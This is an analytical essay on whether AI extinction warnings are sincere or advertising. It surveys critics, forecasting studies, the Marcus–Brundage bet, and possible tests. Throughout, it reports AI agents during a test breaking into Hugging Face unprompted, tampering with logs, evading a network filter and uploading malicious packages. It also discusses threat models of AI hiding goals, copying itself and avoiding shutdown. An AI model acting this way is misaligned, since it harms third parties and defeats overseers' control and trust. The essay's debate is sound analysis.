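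Alexander also attacked the prediction that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections. He argued that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where skill at this kind of forecasting brought no advantage, so people are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that biology does not set the limit, because people forecast well by using data, training and tools, all of which AI will improve. They argued that extra calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but that forecasting needs much less of it. A trained team with simple software can therefore get nearly everything out of the data, they said, and no forecaster could avoid the remaining error.

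That is a reasonable position, but it makes the prediction harder to refute. If the human team may use better and better AI tools, an AI that beats unaided people no longer disproves the prediction. The persuasion study suggests that such help may make little difference, since debaters who had practised against the AI narrowed its lead only slightly.

Other readers objected to the title. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect a gradual path over a few decades to AGI, or something close to it, that could do much of what people do. If so, "normal" is the wrong word. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, saying that in an ideal world a better title would have been "AI as Technology". On this reading, they disagree with many warners mainly about speed and control, and much less about how capable AI might become.

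oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, the blogger included, would like it to be true. That may well be right, but it is the advertising claim turned round. A reader's motive for believing something tells us as little about its truth as a company's motive for saying it.

The Hugging Face attack is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They had argued that the risks arise at deployment, yet OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. They could reply that connecting an agent to a real network is already deployment, but this would make their claim almost empty, because a model connected to nothing can hardly do harm. They could also say that ordinary security would have stopped the attack, which is probably true, but an agent got past OpenAI's network filter in September, after the company had strengthened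 its controls. Their own view of institutions suggests why this happened. If hospitals are slow to adopt new tools, AI companies may be slow to adopt new safety practices while their models improve.

### Marcus, Chollet and Pinker

Gary Marcus was a worried sceptic from the start. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement two months later, and asked why people who believed in an existential risk were working on AI at all. In another part of the interview, published in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he imagined someone using AI to cause mayhem that America would blame on Russia, possibly leading to nuclear war. On extinction he said, "I don't know." His warning to Calcalist (2023) has held up well. He expected more cybercrime, and security holes from AutoGPT, an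 early agent program that wrote code without understanding security.

Marcus's view of the danger has changed little. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea that AI might kill everyone within five years. He did not think that machines were trying to take over, now or soon, though he thought superintelligence would presumably come eventually. But he now blames different people. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, another 2026 post, argued that people who announced the imminent arrival of AGI had wanted to slow AI down but had sped it up. They had given the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival.

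Marcus signed the pause letter and counts it among the doomers' publicity successes, so by his own account he helped them a little. He also claims that investors invest billions more whenever someone warns that AI will kill us all. He may be right, but investors could also see the AI companies' sales rising, and he offers no way to separate the two causes.

In the same post he reprinted a list from the summer of 2025 of things language models could not do. He concluded that it "beggars belief" to expect solutions to all these problems within 24 to 36 months. Readers can check this prediction by the middle of 2028. But he would be right if even one weakness remained, such as failing to follow the rules of chess, and a model with that weakness may still be able to break into a network.

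Two of his other statements are more directly about danger, and both have held up poorly. He was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models acted without human intervention, but a year later hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised an attack that nobody had ordered. He also wrote that the conversation about AGI risk would become relevant only if models could outcompete human scientists, and that he saw no sign of this outside menial work such as autocomplete for programmers. Models arguably do outcompete human scientists in parts of mathematics now, which by his own standard makes the conversation relevant. He was right when he wrote that the models could not judge how likely their own beliefs were to be true, and in 2026 leading models still claimed to have proved false theorems.

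François Chollet, the designer of the ARC-AGI puzzles, revised his view when OpenAI's o3 solved most of them in December 2024. He called it "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He thought o3 probably searched through possible lines of reasoning before it answered, which earlier models did not do, and he did not conclude that scaling had worked after all. He also denied that o3 was AGI, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 are tasks of that kind, and even GPT-6 Astra did not solve them all with the standard software. By Chollet's criterion, then, AGI had not arrived, but the gap was closing quickly.

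In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander accuses the psychologist of never revising his view, claiming that at every GPT level since 2019 Pinker seems to have thought further gains in intelligence implausible. This is an opponent's summary and needs checking against what Pinker wrote each time. Pinker argues, in a passage Alexander quotes, that intelligence is not a single quantity. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that the same growth will eventually make AI more intelligent than people. METR's uneven results for GPT-5 support Pinker's view. But he does not specify in this argument which abilities will stop improving, so it gives little reason to expect that the dangerous ones will.

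### The charge after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". In posts quoted in RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough*, Coxon says his warning is about future systems and that he considers present ones safe for everyday use.

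Coxon claimed that insiders are afraid and that they are right to be. He is a useful witness for the first claim. If the warnings were invented for publicity, executives would sound calmer in private, but he says senior people sounded more alarmed in private and softened their language for the press. RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. Giving up that money is some evidence that he is sincere, but it is not evidence that AI will kill anyone.

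Several critics accepted that the fear was real but still argued that it served as advertising. The charge since 2023 has therefore become less that the warnings are a deliberate trick than that they reflect a sincere belief that happens to be good for business.

Richard Seymour took this line in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said, but disputed the theory behind their fear, in which a system picks up an aim its makers did not intend, such as avoiding being switched off, then hides the aim and gathers power to protect it. He argued that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. He described it as a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it, with no inner life or continuous existence. Researchers may find it convenient to speak of its goals because this predicts its behavior under the conditions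 they have tested. But Seymour argued that such a goal is only a pattern in the output, so it cannot cause anything or give rise to further goals.

This argument is more careful than the dismissals of 2023, and it concedes a lot. If describing a system as having a goal predicts its behaviour, the people in charge have good reason to guard against that behaviour, whatever lies behind it. A thermostat turns the heating on without wanting anything. The model's function may be fixed, but an agent's software feeds its notes and results back into the model at each step, so a project can run for days. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the pattern can also produce new intermediate aims in situations nobody tested. The agents' task was to do well on a test, and no one had told them to break into another company or tamper with logs.

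Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of the essay, gives Seymour's answer that the models did what OpenAI had set them up to do, since it had connected them to tools and relaxed their restrictions for the test. That explains why they hacked something, but not why they attacked Hugging Face or why some tried to cover it up. Seymour also cites the Navier–Stokes proof as an inflated claim, because OpenAI began after two mathematicians had made progress and the Clay Institute still lists the problem as unsolved. The mathematicians' earlier progress is a fair reason to give OpenAI less credit for originality, but the Clay listing means very little, since the institute's rules require a two-year wait.

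Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), a commentary for Fortune, that a warning can be both alarm and advertising. He grants that the risks can be real. But companies that hope for trillion-dollar share sales need investors to believe in an immensely powerful technology, and if AI can end civilisation, he writes, it can surely handle some work emails. He thinks the warnings have this effect whether or not anyone intends it, so only a measurement of the effect, not evidence of sincerity, could count against his claim.

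Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't use the threat of extinction to sell AI to the public. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with scenes of book clubs and children's fan letters. Smith makes the same point by imagining a salesman who says his microwave oven will paralyse its owners and has up to a 25% chance of destroying humanity. Serazio also calls AI deeply unpopular. Warnings may attract investors but put off customers and voters, in which case their overall effect on the companies is uncertain.

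An article in Prospect, a British magazine, objects to the way broadcasters chose their experts. It notes that journalists deferred to a junior researcher because he worked on the technology, and quotes Bender's complaint that they put critics in a "sceptics box". Marcus similarly doubts that people at AI companies know much about how the world works, or about war. This is a strong argument about extinction, which depends on governments, armies and biology as much as on software. It is weaker on how fast AI will improve. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists underestimated AI progress but did better than the superforecasters. The Prospect article also says that AI's real successes come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is no longer true in mathematics, where general-purpose language models have produced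 many of the best results.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) says flatly that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. He is right that nobody has shown a runaway loop, but AI companies do use AI for a growing part of their research. He also lists loss of control among the fears that have not come to pass, though he was writing three months after the Hugging Face attack. Later in the article, he calls it a serious risk that rogue AI might build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure. The second half could be read as the kind of warning that the first half mocks.

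The table shows which of the four original claims these critics still make.

| Critic | AI's abilities are overstated | The feared abilities are not coming soon | Warnings help companies | Warnings distract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour in Jacobin | Yes | Yes, superintelligence is a fantasy | Yes, even if sincere | Yes |
| Marcus | Yes | Yes, but expects them eventually | Yes | Yes |
| Serazio | Leaves open | Leaves open | Yes, intended or not | Not his main point |
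| Prospect | Yes, AGI is meaningless | Yes | Yes, through a myth of genius | Yes |
| Jones | Yes | Partly, but calls rogue AI a serious risk | Yes | Yes |

All five make the advertising claim, which progress in AI cannot refute, and they agree least about what AI will be able to do.

The left, where much of the charge began, has also split. A week before Seymour's essay, Garrison Lovely argued in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that AI does pose existential risks and that managing them means confronting the industry's power. A week after Seymour's essay, Branko Marcetic put the present damage first in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), adding that exaggerating AI's abilities encourages people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. David Futrelle took the opposite side in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*,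 citing the summer's break-ins, including one at RubyGems, a major store of shared code. Researchers said that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

### What the warners changed

Some warners have moved their dates more than once. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's new forecasting model put the full automation of coding several years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, partly because the group had become less confident that AI was already speeding up its own development. In the spring of 2026 the group brought its dates forward again. Metaculus forecasters also moved their date for general AI later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project published its reasons along with the new dates. Frequent changes make a forecast less useful for planning years ahead, but they are better than keeping a date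 that the evidence no longer supports.

Kokotajlo also conceded to an opponent that he had made a mistake in his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about social effects mostly got the direction of change wrong. They report that he admitted this in a podcast discussion with one of them. His record fits their view that abilities are easier to foresee than consequences, which would include extinction.

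Dario Amodei's forecast has become harder to check. Smith reports that he had repeatedly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In September 2026 he declined to give a number, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He said a single figure makes the risk sound like "a roll of the dice", when the chance is very low on the right path and could be even higher on the wrong one. It is sensible to make the forecast depend on what people do, but unless he says which path the world is on, neither a disaster nor a quiet decade would show that he was wrong. He was clearer about policy, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He also told CBS News that the industry had lied for too long about the technology's risks, which, if true, means that companies were once hiding the danger that critics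 accuse them of advertising.

Warners now talk more about dangers short of extinction. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and warned of bioweapons, and he told the television host Jon Stewart that the Hugging Face attack had helped turn his curiosity into alarm. These warnings, especially the one about hacking, are easier to test than a claim about human extinction. But he has not given up the extinction claim, and neither has Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The summary of Lovely's article in Jacobin uses the word "existential" to include extreme disruption of the labour market. If mass unemployment counts, an existential risk becomes much more likely, but the word no longer means what the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement meant.

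Warners who turned to job losses have also faced the charge of criti-hype. Futurism reports that Marcus attributes much of the fear about jobs to propaganda from an industry that wants people to believe in AGI. Cory Doctorow had already said something similar about AI scientists in 2021. At least on jobs, employment figures can eventually settle who was right about the effect, whatever the companies' motives were.

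Time will do much less to settle Hubinger's estimate. Suppose he had put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, and a reader trusts him as much as a critic who puts it at zero. If humanity is still here in ten years, the critic will have given that outcome 100% and Hubinger 90%. The reader should then favor the critic over Hubinger by only 53 to 47, close to the even split she started with.

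## Tests that both sides have agreed on in advance

If a quiet decade will barely show whether warners or critics are right, the two sides need another test, and they should choose it before anyone knows the result. In what researchers call adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly choose the evidence that would change each side's view. Warners and critics have tried this in a forecasting project, a jointly written article and a bet.

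### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough attempt to find such tests, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in its 2022 tournament. It also recruited 11 AI safety and general researchers whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for a million years.

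Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, tried to summarise that person's view, and suggested "cruxes", meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. The two groups and the organisers came up with about 250. The organisers turned 33 into quick forecasting questions and studied four of them more closely. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

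The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

The question expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between the typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.48, or by about 5%.

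The figure is small because of how cruxes work. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person who starts at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average has to equal her present view:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each of the two possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Otherwise, she would already have reason to change her mind. So an answer that would shift her a long way must be unlikely, or the other answer must shift her a long way in the opposite direction. In the matching example, a sceptic who starts at 1% would rise only to 3.4% on bad news.

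For the criti-hype charge, the most important finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* is that progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects explained little of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the worried group). They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the worried group expected by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450.

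Many critics in 2023 doubted that these abilities were coming, but the sceptical superforecasters already expected very capable AI and still thought extinction unlikely. Rapid progress in mathematics or programming therefore counts against Gary Marcus's view but not against theirs. They would become more worried if they saw AI seeking power in the real world, whereas the questions that would most change the worried group's forecasts were about whether researchers learn to make AI share human aims.

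By their own account, the sceptics should have taken notice in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The attack would not settle the METR question, which also requires an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the attack changed their views.

A reader of the institute's summary argued that the worried group's case must be weak if it could not persuade people with excellent forecasting records. This argument deserves some weight, since long chains of argument about the future usually fail somewhere. But most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill concerns political questions that resolve within two years, and in the 2022 tournament they did worse on AI than the specialists. The study was also very small, and many of its worried participants came from the circle of its funder, Open Philanthropy.

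### A workshop that could not find a disagreement

In July 2025 Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland from *AI 2027*, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, listing eleven points of agreement.

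The main concept the two sides share is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI arriving within the next decade would not be normal at all. They thought it possible that AI would match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that in 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably.

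Several of the points concern policy. Nobody has solved the problem of making AI follow human values, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems. Developers should submit to outside audits, governments should build up expertise, and everyone should fear AI improving rapidly in secret.

The agreement rules out some popular tests. High benchmark scores do not count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected them and think they are weak evidence that AI can replace workers, and a flight booking botched by an AI agent does not count against Kokotajlo. Both sides also agreed that in early 2029 the world would probably "still look basically like it does today", and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by then. The mathematical results of 2026 already make the second expectation look shaky, although people chose the problems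 and sometimes steered the work.

The two sides still disagreed about control and recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. At least two of these, that society should give speculative risks a low priority and that it need not prepare for distant ones, are about what to do, so no measurement of AI's abilities could settle them.

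Narayanan and Kapoor accepted one outcome that would refute them. They wrote that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the decade, their view will have "failed and/or is no longer useful". In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the transcript of a July talk, Narayanan again made an exception for recursive self-improvement. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he had earlier set a condition with a nearer deadline, saying he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI released an always-on agent called Dots in the autumn of 2026, so somebody could now test this, but people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general".

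### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Bets force people to be more precise. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet against Musk and that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. But it is almost impossible to judge whether an AI is "smarter than any one human."

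Marcus made a better-defined bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Both have promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the result mostly decides who picks the charities.

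A panel that both men accept will judge the bet. The AI may have some tailoring to each task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. The judges may allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. The table shows each task's status in late November 2026, when nobody was known to have run a full test on the bet's terms.

| Task | Best evidence so far |
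|---|---|
| Follow a new film, its jokes and its plot twists | No direct test |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Models do well on long passages, which are much shorter than novels |
| Write *New York Times*-quality obituaries and short biographies with nothing invented | Doubtful, since AI prose is still weak |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Mixed: high scores on ARC-AGI-3, poor learning in a complex board game |
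| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | No direct test |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents finish week-long tasks, but nobody has shown freedom from bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not close |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not close |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | Arguable in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form software can check | Probably the closest |

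Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in July 2026 that AI struggled to improve at board games with practice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, a November newsletter that describes breakthroughs everywhere else, calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

Marcus is most vulnerable on the mathematics task. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted how well AI would do at mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But the rules for converting proofs are strict. After a mathematician objected to the original wording, both sides proposed a test on 20 papers from different fields that requires success on every one. Software has accepted AI-written proofs of very hard theorems, but the task requires a faithful conversion of the published argument, and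 Anders Hansen's team found that OpenAI's code for Navier–Stokes did not follow the argument in its paper.

Marcus is still the favourite, because he needs AI to fail only three of the tasks. If it fails the book and screenplay tasks, as seems likely, Brundage needs it to pass all eight others, including the Nobel-calibre discovery and two that allow no invented facts or cases. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 early forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance.

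Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so a win for Brundage would seriously weaken the claim that such AI is far off. But a win for Marcus would provide little evidence about how dangerous AI is, because the list doesn't include hacking, persuasion or AI research.

### Dates that will soon pass

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that will resolve even sooner. In its April and May survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, and other accounts put it at four hours. Todd, a member of the institute's expert panel, had forecast six hours and thought in October that he was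 on track.

The panel also estimated when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR's November tests put the 50% horizon, the length of task AI completes half the time, at about 40 hours. In recent models, the 50% horizon has been roughly five to eleven times the 80% horizon, which suggests an 80% horizon of about four to eight hours. This calculation is rough because METR's longest tasks rely partly on estimated human times, but even the superforecasters' date looks late.

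General AI is much harder to resolve. The institute defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected them to agree in 2050 if they did so by then. The experts' median forecasts have underestimated the speed of progress on the software and mathematics benchmarks that have resolved. Those misses don't show that 2050 is wrong, though, because covering every mainly non-physical occupation is a very demanding condition.

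The panel itself will decide whether general AI exists, so a forecast about it is partly a forecast about colleagues' opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two on a similar question and had to correct its report, *Introducing LEAP*. The correction explains that the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, which the report had presented as a 23% chance of the scenario. Voting is a reasonable way to settle a vague question, but a slow-moving panel could delay official recognition of general AI for years.

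The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained a new method. They assume that the part of the speed-up that AI adds to coding grows exponentially:

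*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*<sub>0</sub> − 1) × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

Here *u*<sub>0</sub> is the present speed-up and *d* is the time it takes the added part (the speed-up minus 1) to double. Kokotajlo estimated that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that the added part doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

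The date depends heavily on the assumed speedup and how fast it grows. If AI now speeds programmers up by only 4%, the low value that Kokotajlo takes from METR's second developer trial, the date moves to spring 2030. If the speedup doubles every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date moves to November 2027. Given the results of METR's first trial, such surveys are weak evidence for the earlier date.

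In November the group shortened its forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They mean AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

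This forecast creates the near-term disagreement that the 2025 workshop could not find, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected 2027 to look much like 2025. Not all warners share the forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives the 2027 date a chance of somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

The condition about slowing down could spoil the test. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, and their leaders have called for a slower pace. If 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, the forecasters could blame the pauses. The forecast would be much easier to judge if they said now how long a pause must last to excuse a miss.

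### What could test the advertising claim

No benchmark can test the claim that companies' AI warnings are advertising, because a score is the same whether the company published it to warn people, to attract investors or both. Showing why a company gave a warning also requires different evidence from showing how the warning affected its money and influence.

Internal documents are the best evidence of motive. Emails in which executives planned an extinction warning as marketing would strongly support the critics, while emails showing that executives overruled their sales staff to issue one would weaken the critics' case. Mowshowitz's *AI #188* reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale has leaked. A prospectus is useful evidence because investors can sue a company that misleads them. If a company warns the public about extinction but tells investors only about ordinary business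 risks, critics would have good reason to doubt its sincerity. Including the warning in the prospectus would be weaker evidence that the company was sincere, since lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

Acting on a warning at the company's own expense is also evidence, but the cost can be hard to measure. Marcus recounts that in early 2026 Anthropic resisted letting the US military use its AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human control, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that Claude then rose to first place in the App Store, from 120th in January, apparently because people admired the company's stand. The refusal lost Anthropic a powerful customer but also won it many new ones, so counting only the loss would overestimate the sacrifice.

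Researchers could test the effect directly by showing investors or business customers the same description of an AI company, adding an extinction warning to half the copies at random, and asking how much they would invest or spend. This would separate the effect of the warning from that of the company's sales or new models, and it would cost far less than the biology trial.

### A catastrophe that has not happened

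Waiting until 2100 would settle little more than waiting out Hubinger's ten years. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's final estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If no catastrophe happens by then, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should favour the sceptics by only about 56 to 44. If the worried group had assigned two of its 20 percentage points to the years before 2030, reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would barely move that reader from an even split.

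If no AI takeover happens, that counts more against people who gave it a high probability and an early date. Someone who put a 50% chance on a takeover by the end of 2027 would lose half their credibility, relative to a confident sceptic, if it did not happen. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano recently spoke of a potential takeover within six to twelve months. Without a probability, we can't work out how much a year without a takeover should count against him.

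Warnings can lead people to prevent the harm predicted. Three participants in the collaboration lowered their estimates because people had started to take precautions, and if the precautions work, the record will look the same as if the danger had never existed. But the worried group agreed that the absence of smaller signs would reassure them. If AI progressed for years and serious testing never found a system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, that would be better evidence for the sceptics than years without deaths.

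### Observations that would count

The table lists evidence that would count against each side on the four claims in the charge. Each entry would weaken one side's case but not settle the argument. The forecast claim has three rows because its critics deny different things.

| Claim | Against the critics | Against the warners | Who could measure it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings overstate what AI can do now | Outsiders reproduce the announced ability | Outsiders cannot reproduce it, or trials show little practical use | AISI, METR, software maintainers, trial teams | Within months of each announcement |
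| AI will not soon do AI researchers' work | Auditors confirm that a company prefers AI to its human researchers | People still do the essential work, with no agreed slowdown | METR, with access to the companies | End of 2027 for AI Futures, end of 2028 for Mowshowitz |
| AI will not soon escape control | Testers find a model that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | Serious tests of much stronger models keep finding nothing | METR, AISI | 2030 |
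| General AI is not coming soon | AI does eight of Marcus's ten tasks | It does far fewer, which is weak evidence about danger | The bet's judges | End of 2027, with a ruling perhaps months later |
| Warnings help companies | Warnings reduce investment or sales, and private papers match public fears | Warnings raise them, or papers show a marketing plan | Courts, regulators, researchers running experiments | Experiments could start now; documents have no date |
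| Warnings distract from present harms | Coverage and funding of present harms hold up when extinction warnings increase | They fall, with no other obvious cause | Media researchers, funders, legislatures | Data since 2023 already exist |

Outsiders can run most of these tests, but the one on AI research depends on the companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress had stayed steady apart from one jump, and that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when METR includes unreleased models. That may be why Epoch's index, which tracks the public frontier, had looked steady.

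METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those bottlenecks to hold AI back. The simplest way to improve this test before the end of 2027 would be for Anthropic to let a critic chosen by Narayanan and Kapoor read the redacted analysis in confidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion.
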